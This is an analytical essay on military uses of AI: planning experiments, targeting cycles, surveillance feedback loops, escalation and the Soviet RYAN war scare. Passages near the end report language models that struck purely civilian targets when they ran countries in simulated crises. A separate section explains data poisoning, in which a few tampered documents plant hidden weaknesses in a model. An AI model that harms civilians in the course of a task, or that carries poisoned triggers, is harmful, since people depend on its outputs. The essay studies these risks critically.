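The machines were less impressive on quality in DASH 2. The Department of War said the software was as accurate as people, and reported one case in which a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Claude said that not all the machines' options were workable. For example, he described a proposal to use a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud, where the sensor would work poorly. He expected developers to fix such problems, and thought two weeks had been too short to build in the checks.

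Two of the companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Collins reports that the systems ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. A crew that spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem, so in practice it would look at the top few, and the ranking would eliminate the rest.

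A long list of options is also less of a safeguard than it seems, because all the options can share a flaw. If the software doesn't account for cloud, for example, a cloudy day can spoil all 300 options.

DASH 3 is the strongest evidence for using machines to write plans. Fewer than half of the plans produced by trained people worked, compared with 97 per cent of those from the best system, which took a fraction of the time. An air force that refused such help would be accepting many bad plans. Each plan had to account for risk, fuel, timing, the mix of aircraft and routes, which people find hard to keep consistent under pressure and software handles well.

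But the 97 per cent is for the best system and the 48 per cent is for typical human performance, so the comparison favours the machines. DVIDS doesn't give the other systems' average or the number of plans the percentages are based on. The simulation also didn't fully include weather, so staff added it by hand, for example by telling crews that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the systems had overcome the kind of mistake Claude reported from DASH 2. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but he warned that language models may have trouble with military jargon.

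A plan can also be "workable" without being right. A plan to destroy a bridge can have enough fuel, the correct bombs and a safe route home, and still be wrong because refugees are using the bridge. The published scores give no indication that the tests measured this kind of error.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. She was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more as she used them. Her description seems sensible, but a crew given a plan that is 80 per cent finished may work on the remaining 20 per cent without asking whether to attack at all.

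MASH, a larger experiment in May 2026, combined tools from the first three DASH events, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Software helped identify targets, match weapons to them and generate courses of action. One captain said his team could finish five or six tasks in an hour, up from one (商傳媒, *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍*, 2026). *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends matched the previous tests and that analysis was continuing.

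Joining tools together raises the standard each one has to meet. If three successive steps are each right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrects errors between them, the whole chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent a step, it is right about 73 per cent of the time. The crews in Las Vegas could correct errors between tools, but the more tasks they have to finish in an hour, the less time they have to do so. These tools may soon leave the laboratory. After another DASH event, reported in September 2026, an Air Force officer said that the event's design allows proven tools to move to the classified networks where crews will use them in operations (ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

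### A faster air tasking cycle

The 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes shows what commanders could gain from AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the CSET report's two authors saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly lose patience with the cycle. Even when everything went well, three or four days passed between his guidance and the strike. Air forces keep a few aircraft on alert for urgent targets, but too few to handle several dozen targets that a commander suddenly wants to move up the list.

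The delay comes from the number of resources planners have to coordinate. Each target needs a suitable weapon, an aircraft that can carry it past the local air defences, a qualified crew, escorts and a tanker at the right place and time. A cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. When the best match isn't available for one of them, planners have to change the plans for others.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see the most promise for AI in three parts of this work. A shared database could replace the spreadsheets and slides that staff now use to list targets. Scheduling software could assign aircraft to missions. AI could also write the long, rigidly formatted orders and produce versions for allies that omit information those allies aren't allowed to see. They don't think AI can replace human judgement in planning the missions.

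The shared database may matter most for safety. When two headquarters hold different versions of a target list, one may have taken a building off its list while the other still plans to bomb it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such mix-ups can kill civilians or friendly troops. Software that keeps one current list would prevent many of these ordinary clerical errors.

Faster planning could also make outdated information less of a problem. Staff are supposed to finish the target list 36 hours before the day of the strikes begins. By the end of that day the list is 60 hours old, and aircraft may still be taking off to strike targets that no one has rechecked. If AI allowed staff to finish the list 12 hours before the day begins, it would be at most 36 hours old, and strikes would be less likely to kill families who had recently moved into a targeted building.

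That benefit depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check targets later and more carefully, or to plan more strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote on X in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, and that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. If the steps before the final decision take seconds, the decision becomes the slowest step, and whoever makes it will come under pressure to hurry.

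### Wide access and uneven checking

The US military has chosen to spread these tools quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy" and promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. The strategy memo calls for giving all three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American models, at every level of classification, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that the memo gives the Pentagon's digital and AI office authority to make units' data available to such software.

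Hegseth had already introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that personnel can use to research subjects, format documents and analyse images or video. In 2025 a senior Pentagon official had said that fewer than 50,000 people in the department used AI in their jobs. TechRadar reported that GenAI.mil alone later had more than 1.3 million users, who entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. The rise is large, but 30 million prompts would be only about 23 per person, or roughly one a week, so many users are probably still beginners. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, nobody has established whether GenAI.mil was the tool used in the ship's case.

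US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before acting on it, and that different parts of the military and the intelligence services use different tools under inconsistent instructions and safety standards. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how having a person involved would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Veteran intelligence officials said that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily.

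There is a case for letting units set their own rules, because checks strict enough for an analyst who reports nuclear cargo would waste the time of a clerk who uses a chatbot to tidy a leave request. But the ship's case involved several organisations, and the people who received the report could not know what checks the analyst's office required. The intelligence came from Hawaii, an analyst elsewhere in Special Operations Command interpreted it, and forces in the Middle East prepared to act. A common rule could apply only to reports that might lead to the use of force.

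Such a rule would have to do more than label documents as "AI-assisted". Once most reports pass through a chatbot for spelling and layout, nearly all will carry the label, and readers will stop noticing it. The analyst in the ship's case used AI twice, and the error came only from the first use, which was to identify the cargo. A useful label would record that a machine identified the cargo and name the person who checked the answer against the manifest, or record that nobody did.

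## How reliance on data expands surveillance

When a system gives a poor answer because it lacks data, the obvious remedy is to collect more, such as images of launchers in snow or a newer photograph of a school. When the missing data concerns people, collecting more means watching more people, including many whom nobody suspects of anything. The extra data can also mislead, because an army finds more incidents where it looks more often, people who know about the surveillance change their habits, and opponents can plant false data.

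### Gaps as a reason to collect more

Israel's Unit 8200 wanted a chatbot that could use its intercepts to answer questions about individuals. Existing language models handled the standard Arabic of newspapers but not spoken dialects, and the internet has few transcripts of casual conversation. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, the unit therefore trained its own model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, including some from intercepted Palestinian conversations. The project's lead said in a public lecture that his team had tried to collect all the Arabic data Israel had ever held.

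One source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say they are waiting outside the school. The call has no intelligence value, but the source called such calls "gold" for training. An agency teaching a model how people talk therefore has a good reason to keep millions of them, and the usual limit on collection, that somebody must find a person or a call suspicious, no longer applies.

Unit 8200's earlier software missed key Arabic slang. One argument for the model is that it might handle the dialect better and recognise a joke that the older software would flag as a threat. Three security sources confirmed that the project existed, but the model was still in training in late 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had started using it. The army declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals oversee its tools to ensure accuracy.

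An agency that has collected such an archive can use it for other purposes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* describes a system, running since 2022, that stores Palestinians' everyday calls on Microsoft's commercial cloud. Three Unit 8200 sources said the system had helped prepare air strikes.

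In the United States, intelligence agencies are under pressure to use public and commercial data. The Cipher Brief's *From Secrets to Sensors* argues that they should rebuild themselves around such data and use it for warning and targeting. Its examples include environmental sensors and crowdsourced reports of disease. An intelligence official quoted in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* described combining "dozens, if not thousands" of sources into a picture that updates every 15 minutes.

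### Civilian data in military systems

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) explains that armies combine their own sensor data and secret reports with data they can buy or download because decision-support systems generally work better with more data. The gain can be large. For example, an Iranian business listing showed that the building in Minab was a school, but the Pentagon's own database did not.

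Mixing civilian and military data also creates risks for civilians. Suppose a clinic's patients report fevers through an app, and an army adds the reports to its map of where people are. Patients who find out may stop reporting, so health workers would learn of outbreaks later. An enemy may also falsify the reports to mislead the army, and the clinic would then receive false figures too.

Data centres used by militaries can become targets. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that putting military data and models on shared commercial clouds makes civilian infrastructure "more plausibly targetable". In March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*, mainly supported civilian services such as banking and healthcare. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues for keeping personal data and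 military systems separate from commercial AI models. Separation would reduce these risks, but militaries would also lose useful sources of data.

### Why watched places produce more records

Suppose two districts have the same amount of militant activity, but past patrols recorded 60 incidents in the north and 40 in the south. An army has 100 sensors, and each records one new incident a month in either district. If software divides the sensors in proportion to past records, the 60 in the north record 60 incidents a month and the 40 in the south record 40. If it sends every sensor to the district with more records, the south gets none.

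| | North | South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting records | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Shared in proportion, after one month | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Shared in proportion, after two months | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| All sensors in the north, after one month | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| All sensors in the north, after two months | 260 | 40 | 87% |

The correct share is 50 per cent, and neither method gets closer to it. Sharing in proportion still looks accurate, because the software predicts that 60 per cent of new records will come from the north, and 60 per cent do. The shell forecast that matched a rationed supply had the same fault.

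*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved more general results for software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Its model is an urn of balls that represent crime records and are coloured by district. Each day, a ball is drawn and the officer goes to the district matching its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

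When the two crime rates are equal, the shares eventually settle at levels that depend only on the starting records and luck. With 60 and 40 balls at the start, the north's final share will typically be within about five percentage points of 60 per cent. With 6 and 4, it will typically be within about 15 points. An army that starts with few records can therefore end up with a much larger error, and collecting more data in the same way will not correct it.

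When the rates differ even slightly, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10 and 11 per cent, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the police. This can take a very long time. If those two districts start with equal records, the quieter one's records must grow about a thousandfold before the other has twice as many, which would take longer than most wars last. A larger difference speeds up the process, and so does discarding old records, because new ones then count for more. In simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, each old record had a 1 per cent chance of being discarded each day. Within 1,000 days, the model was sending all its police to the busier of two regions, which should have received 57 per cent.

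Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. If these reports count equally with crimes that officers find themselves, the paper's equation puts the busier Oakland region's share at about 60 per cent, only three points too high. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

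They also propose giving each record less weight the more closely the police were watching the place it came from, a correction that needs no outside reports. In the example with sensors, the software would keep 40 per cent of new northern records and 60 per cent of new southern ones, leaving 24 from each district. Both totals then grow equally, and the north's old surplus of 20 matters less each month. The correction cannot work if the south has no sensors, because there would be no southern records to weight. The army therefore has to keep watching a district that looks quiet, which burdens the people living there.

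### What carries over from policing to war

The same loop can arise in war when militaries use past detections to choose where to point sensors next. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* reports that the US Air Force has experimented with "predictive sensor tasking" using live data. Its description doesn't mention whether the software corrects for how closely each place was already being watched, so these experiments may not have the problem.

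Some conditions of war make the loop stronger. Residents of an occupied district are less likely to call the army than Oakland residents are to call the police, so the army has fewer outside reports to correct its records. Ensign and colleagues also assume that every recorded crime is real, but a military record may be only a suspicion. If a sensor wrongly flags 1 per cent of observations in a district with no militants, 1,000 observations produce 10 false records and 10,000 produce 100, so the district will seem more dangerous as the army watches it more.

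The effect is also weaker when a satellite photographs the whole province every day, because both districts then get equal coverage, at least for things visible from above. It can also weaken if militants move, because an army with a fixed idea of where they are stops finding them there and has to look elsewhere.

Reporting from the West Bank fits part of this pattern. +972 Magazine's sources said that smaller language models already search intercepts for anger at the occupation or signs of "troublemaking", and that the lists of suspects keep growing. Commanders choose whom to arrest from these lists, and one source said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month". A vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be extended and involves no charge or trial. Without a trial, there is no acquittal on record to correct a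 mistaken suspicion, and an analyst may later treat the arrest itself as evidence, which is a form of label bias. But the sources didn't say that the models learn from arrests, so their accounts are better evidence that surveillance has led to more arrests than that a feedback loop exists.

### How people adapt to surveillance

Suppose 1,000 fighters and 2,000 civilians in a city use a messaging app, so a third of its users are fighters. After word spreads that the army is monitoring the app, 900 fighters and 100 civilians stop using it, and only 5 per cent of the remaining 2,000 users are fighters. A model trained on the old records will mostly flag civilians, and the army has a reason to start monitoring whatever the fighters use instead.

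In 2026, US forces were themselves tracked with the help of AI. MizarVision, a firm in Hangzhou, China, uses AI to label aircraft, ships and air defences in satellite images and combines the results with public flight and shipping data. FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations* describes how the firm followed a US Navy patrol jet from Bahrain to a part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier Abraham Lincoln was known to be operating, and concluded that the jet was probably protecting the ship. On 27 February, about a day before the war began, MizarVision posted pictures of F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base.

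Iran later attacked some of the bases MizarVision had shown. US Defense Intelligence Agency officials judged that Iran was using the firm's data to plan strikes, according to ABC News reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. Their judgement is stronger evidence than the attacks alone, since Iran could have found large air bases without help. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards also bought a satellite in September 2024 and used it to watch US bases. The satellite had belonged to a network operated by the Chinese company Chang Guang. China's foreign ministry has called reports linking Chinese commercial satellites to the strikes untrue.

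The firms may exaggerate what they can do. A second Hangzhou company, Jing'an Technology, published what it said was a recording of two US stealth bombers communicating, then deleted it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reports that US officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could intercept such communications. Analysts also noted that the US operation to capture Venezuela's president had surprised Beijing, although MizarVision claims to have tracked the build-up months in advance.

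The United States responded by changing what others could observe. When asked about adversaries sharing intelligence with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "we move things around". If the Navy also sent patrol jets over empty sea, a model that had learned to find carriers by following the jets would report carriers that weren't there.

The government also tried to restrict the data. In April it asked American companies to withhold images of the Middle East, and Planet Labs limited access to its pictures from 9 March onwards. In May the State Department sanctioned MizarVision, Chang Guang and a third Chinese company, The Earth Eye, which it said had supplied images to Iran. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported in late November that the government had asked companies to restrict distribution because it was concerned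 that Iran could use the images to target US troops.

Limits on American satellite companies may protect troops, but they don't stop Chinese satellites from taking pictures. The limits also keep images from journalists and aid groups, who may need them to find out whether a strike hit a barracks or a school.

### False data meant for machines

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a model learns from or retrieves. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) contrasts it with propaganda, which works only if people see it. A planted falsehood can affect an analyst who never reads the original source, because a model has absorbed it and repeats it in a summary.

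In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore distinguishes poisoning from two other ways to counter AI. An attacker can alter the algorithm itself, or use camouflage that makes a model misread operational data. Poisoning in White's sense affects training data, often long before a war, and its effect may stay hidden until a particular situation triggers it.

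Adding more clean data may not offset the effect of poisoned data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a joint study by Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Security Institute in which 250 tampered documents were enough to create a hidden weakness in a language model, whatever the model's size. An army that gathers text from everywhere to fill gaps in its data therefore gives opponents more places to plant false documents.

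Poisoning can also defeat human review. Hershkovitz points out that people and models both learn from sources such as Wikipedia, where the Russian-linked Pravda network has placed manipulated content. An analyst who checks a chatbot's claim against Wikipedia may find the same falsehood there and mistake it for confirmation. A check is useful only if it uses a source the attacker could not reach, such as a patrol's observation.

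Hershkovitz's four main cases are a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to misbehave, manipulation of Wikipedia and a public image collection, the Pravda network, and a medical dosing model. None involves a military system. They show that poisoning can work, but not how often it would get past an army's defences. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI's vulnerabilities are not new in kind, but that their consequences have changed once forces depend on these systems. Armies have long fed each other false reports. The main difference between a poisoned model and a deceived officer is that many headquarters may use copies of the model.

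*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) advocates covert US operations to corrupt adversaries' AI systems. The effects would be hard to contain where both sides and civilians train systems on the same public data. White warns that poisoned data can spread into civilian and humanitarian systems and may be impossible to remove completely. The law offers limited protection, because the rules of armed conflict apply once a conflict exists and most poisoning would happen earlier.

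If an opponent's deception makes a targeting system strike civilians, it can also be unclear whether the system's user or the deceiver is responsible. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik proposes deciding this by whether the deceiver could have foreseen the harm.

Fear of planted data can do damage even when nobody has planted any. A US counter-intelligence official told Defense One that scalable deception will make every source "increasingly suspect". Analysts may then disregard a genuine post showing families sheltering in a building. An essay in War on the Rocks recommends that the US military use AI agents to separate real online content from synthetic. This may be necessary, but machines would then read even more of what civilians write.

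### When more observation spares civilians

More observation can also save lives. A drone that watches a street before a strike may show children entering a building that the database lists as a barracks. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that AI could help militaries improve their record, though she thinks humans should remain accountable.

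The benefit of extra drone time to civilians depends on how an army uses it. In a hypothetical case, an army plans 100 strikes, 10 of them on buildings with civilians inside, and has 100 spare drone-hours. If it watches each building for an hour, detects the civilians in 8 of the 10 and cancels those strikes, two strikes hit civilians. If it uses the hours to find 50 more targets, five of them with civilians inside, and strikes all 150 without checking, 15 strikes hit civilians. The army collects the same number of hours of video in both cases.

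Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* notes that cutting the time for identifying targets from a year to a month also leaves less time to verify them. Better aim doesn't make up for less verification. Articles of War's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* notes that a strike counts as precise if it hits its intended target, even if that target is a school.

More observation is therefore easiest to justify when it answers a specific question about an imminent strike, such as who is in the building now, and the answer reaches someone who can still call the strike off. Collecting everyone's phone calls in case they prove useful is much harder to justify. Watching a building for an hour requires no file on the people who live nearby, and it can reveal a family that moved in last week and is not in any database.

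## How machine errors feed the action-reaction cycle

A rival can see what an army does but usually not why. If one side arms its bombers because of a false detection, the other side can see the armed bombers in satellite images but can't tell from them that the cause was an error.

In an action-reaction cycle, each side responds to the other's moves, or to its interpretation of them. During a crisis, these moves are alerts, deployments and threats, and the cycle can run in days or hours. Over years, each side buys and fields faster weapons and faster decision software because the other does.

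### From a misread signal to a real alert

Suppose country A's image model labels a dozen fuel lorries near the border with country B as missile launchers. A's commanders can't rule out an attack, so they move their bombers from one large base to several small airfields. B's warning software was trained on data from years of peace, when A rarely dispersed its bombers, so it flags the move as preparation for war. B then moves its launchers out of their garrison to hide them, and A's model correctly detects them.

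A fresh photograph is normally one of the best checks on a machine's output, and on the first day it would have exposed the error by showing lorries. A photograph taken on the third day shows launchers and so seems to confirm the first detection, even though B moved them only because A had reacted to a mistake.

Each round of action and reaction also leaves less time to check. A might have allowed 12 hours to look into the lorries. Once B's launchers are on the move, A's commanders fear losing their bombers on the ground and may allow only two hours. If the next satellite pass is six hours away, they have to decide without it. A third party could also plant the first signal deliberately. In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, Beijing would have seen an American boarding party without seeing the chatbot's error behind it.

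B's software has misread A's bomber dispersal because a frightened country may disperse its bombers without planning an attack. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that A is about to attack, and that A would disperse its bombers 90 per cent of the time before an attack and 5 per cent of the time in an ordinary week. Software using those figures would put the chance of an attack at about 1.8 per cent after the dispersal. But if A is frightened, it might disperse its bombers 60 per cent of the time without planning an attack. The correct figure would then be about 0.15 per cent, so the software would have overestimated the danger about twelvefold.

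Both figures are small, but states take precautions against small risks. Under the formula used for the launcher strike, B should act whenever the chance of attack exceeds 1 per cent if being caught unprepared is 99 times as bad as a needless precaution. The software's figure is above that threshold and the correct one is far below it. The calculation assumes that a needless precaution does little harm, which is true only if A doesn't react to it. If B counted the risk that A would see hidden launchers as a sign that B plans to attack, its threshold would be higher.

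### The chance of a false alarm in a 90-day crisis

Suppose each side's warning system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious false alarm on any day, independent of other days and of the other side. The chance that one side has at least one false alarm during a 90-day crisis is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The chance of at least one across both sides is 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 84 per cent. Cutting the daily rate to 0.1 per cent lowers these chances to about 9 and 16 per cent.

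The 1 per cent is only an illustration. These figures are the chance that somebody will have to recognise and reject a false alarm, not the chance of war.

When each side reacts to the other's alarms, the alarms are no longer independent. This doesn't change the 84 per cent chance of at least one alarm, because there is nothing to react to until the first one happens, but it makes further alarms more likely. If alarms are independent, the chance that one is followed by three more on successive days, alternating between the two sides, is 0.01³, or one in a million. If each alarm leads to precautions that set off the other side's system half the time, the chance rises to 0.5³, or one in eight.

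Persistent faults also break the assumption that alarms are independent. A badly adjusted radar, for example, may raise an alarm five days running. If all alarms came in five-day runs but their average number stayed the same, the chance of at least one alarm on either side in 90 days would fall from 84 to about 30 per cent. But commanders may find five alarms in a row much harder to dismiss than one.

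### The competition for speed

*Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) links the current race for military AI to the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. It describes a possible future in which software observes, interprets, decides and acts at machine speed, with limited human oversight.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each need 60 minutes to decide how to respond to an alert, and A buys software that cuts this to 20. B's commanders fear that A could strike before they decide, so they buy similar software. Neither side is now ahead, and both have lost 40 minutes in which someone might have noticed an error, such as lorries misidentified as missile launchers. Either side would find it hard to justify slowing down alone, because a slow headquarters is safe only if its rival gives it time. The case for speed is strongest in air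 defence, where crews may have seconds to stop a missile, and much weaker for the decision to start a war.

Boyd's theory of the decision loop came from dogfights, but Raska explains that Boyd looked beyond speed in its later form and thought the real advantage lay in disrupting an opponent's understanding until it gave way to confusion and panic. That panic helps a fighter pilot, but a government gains nothing from it in a rival's nuclear headquarters. Raska also warns of a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability reinterpret almost every event. He argues this without reporting a test, but his concern fits the bomber example, in which B's software misinterpreted a reaction to an error by A's software.

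Machine errors can also lead states to buy weapons. If state A's software counts 130 launchers when state B has 100, A may buy 30 more of its own. B counts those correctly and buys 30 to match, so it now has the 130 launchers that A's software had wrongly counted.

In the early 1980s, the arms race made a crisis more dangerous. The United States planned to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles by placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, these could reach Soviet soil in less than ten minutes. Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had the KGB tell its stations abroad that their search for signs of a surprise attack had become especially urgent.

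### RYAN: agents, indicators and a computer

That search had begun in 1981 under the name RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents call it VRYAN, adding the word for "surprise". A historical study by the CIA (1997) describes it as a new collection programme to give early warning of American intentions. The study judged that genuine fear was a better explanation for the Soviet alert than a scare tactic, which is how some observers had dismissed it.

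Agents looked for signs that a government was preparing for war. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a history based largely on Eastern European archives, lists many of them. The signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, museums closing to move their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Military signs included troops receiving protective suits and more intensive maintenance of nuclear missiles.

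Most of these signs have innocent explanations, and a few signs on a long list will nearly always be present. The final version, completed in 1986, had 292 indicators. If each had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary week, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about 95 per cent of weeks.

The KGB saw this problem. Wolf (1984), *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, records talks in August 1984 between Markus Wolf, who ran foreign intelligence for East Germany's Stasi, and a KGB general named Shapkin. Shapkin warned against being deceived by a large number of enemy measures. But he also saw that a real attack might need few visible preparations, because about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness. He wanted to limit the list to steps without which a surprise attack would be impossible.

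The reporting rules made matters worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said that stations had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. An officer who walked past a full car park was well placed to judge whether it meant anything, but he had to report it regardless. Headquarters could then take the reports as evidence of danger and ask for more. Officers were following a checklist instead of their own judgement, whether or not a computer processed the results.

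*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes how the computer compared the two superpowers using a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including agents' reports. The computer calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power. Like the scores for strike plans, this result depended on weights that people had chosen, and no later event could show whether the correct figure was 45 per cent or 60.

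Declassified American accounts differ on what the number was for. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the main account. Its summary describes the model as a warning that the Soviet Union had become weak enough to justify a Soviet first strike. A 1988 intelligence estimate quoted in the review describes it as a warning that the United States might attack, on the assumption that a country with decisive superiority would be tempted to. The first use is more dangerous because an error in the weights could become a reason to start a war. But the two uses are closely connected, since a state that expects an attack may want to strike first.

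### How much the model mattered

Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's finding that the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the scare. The 1988 estimate more cautiously described it as possible that the model's results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

Miles thinks even this overstates RYAN's role. In his account, it was still a research project in November 1983, run by scientists at a KGB institute. A month earlier, the head of KGB foreign intelligence had told the Stasi that the central decisions were still to come. Many officials distrusted the idea. Wolf called it a waste of time, and a senior party official pointed out that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks.

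Wolf's note supports Miles on the timing. The KGB set up a dedicated RYAN division only in July 1984, and was still deciding how to organise the programme's 300 posts. However, American analysts thought the computer model might have contributed to Soviet fears as early as 1981. Both could be right if a model comparing national strength was running well before the system for processing agents' reports was ready. RYAN is therefore weak evidence that a computer brought the world close to war, though it is good evidence of how a frightened state collects alarming information.

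### Able Archer and the war scare of 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Jones and colleagues describe details that could have looked like preparations for a real attack. In the wider series of exercises, 170 flights under radio silence brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and participants sometimes referred to bomber flights as nuclear "strikes".

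The advisory board found that the Soviet side reacted by putting air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Jones and colleagues add that the Soviet side flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness in response, and the cycle went no further. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him how worried the Soviet leaders might be. It concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

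Historians disagree about how close war came. Miles argues that claims of a near miss rest mostly on Gordievsky's recollections. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and reported that it didn't reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications signals and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership body, discussed only domestic matters at its next meeting, on 15 November.

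Miles also notes that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. The argument is strong, though slightly weaker if the suspension of flights did last until the 10th.

The evidence for a more general fear is stronger. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), including a secret speech by Andropov, show that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, a first strike under cover of that autumn's exercises. Many KGB files remain closed, and censors have removed much of the intercepted material from the American review. Judging by the public record, some Soviet leaders probably feared an eventual American attack, but there is little evidence that they nearly launched their own in November.

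### Petrov's false alarm

Six weeks before the exercise, on 26 September, a Soviet satellite warning system had reported a mass launch of American missiles. The system gave at most 25 minutes' warning. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, immediately dismissed the alarm as false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his conclusion.

Officers still decided whether the warning was real, so judgement had not passed to the machine. Under a rule like the one for KGB stations, Petrov would have had to pass on the warning whatever he thought of it, and his superiors might have received it without his doubts. Miles takes the superiors' quick agreement with Petrov as further evidence that they weren't expecting an attack. Officers who were expecting one might have been slower to accept that the satellites were wrong.

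### Language models in simulated crises

Real cases are not reliable evidence of how often machine advice leads to unnecessary wars. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) points out that if a state strikes first because AI interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack, it is nearly impossible to show afterwards that the interpretation was wrong. Nobody can observe what the other side would have done without the strike. Decisions to go to war also usually involve a new enemy, so past cases offer little to learn from.

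Researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models control eight countries in simulated crises and scored how far the countries escalated over time. The same year Hua and colleagues used models to replay the two world wars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, adapts Rivera's program to examine which targets the models choose.

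Each of Drinkall's simulations has six countries, all run by copies of the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country gives its reasons and picks three actions from a menu of 30 that includes messages, de-escalation, cyber operations and air strikes. Another component summarises what happened, and the countries respond. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 30 simulations each. The story was always the same, but the setting was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

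All three models sometimes chose to strike purely civilian targets. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use site, such as a power station, based on real attacks. The average was 28.4 deaths per strike for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the models, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

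Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation. Five of the 30 available actions are strikes on civilian sites, so as a baseline, choosing at random would produce 42 such strikes. The models mostly avoided these options, and even Llama chose them in only about 1.4 per cent of cases. That is still far too often for a system whose plans an overworked staff might approve without much checking.

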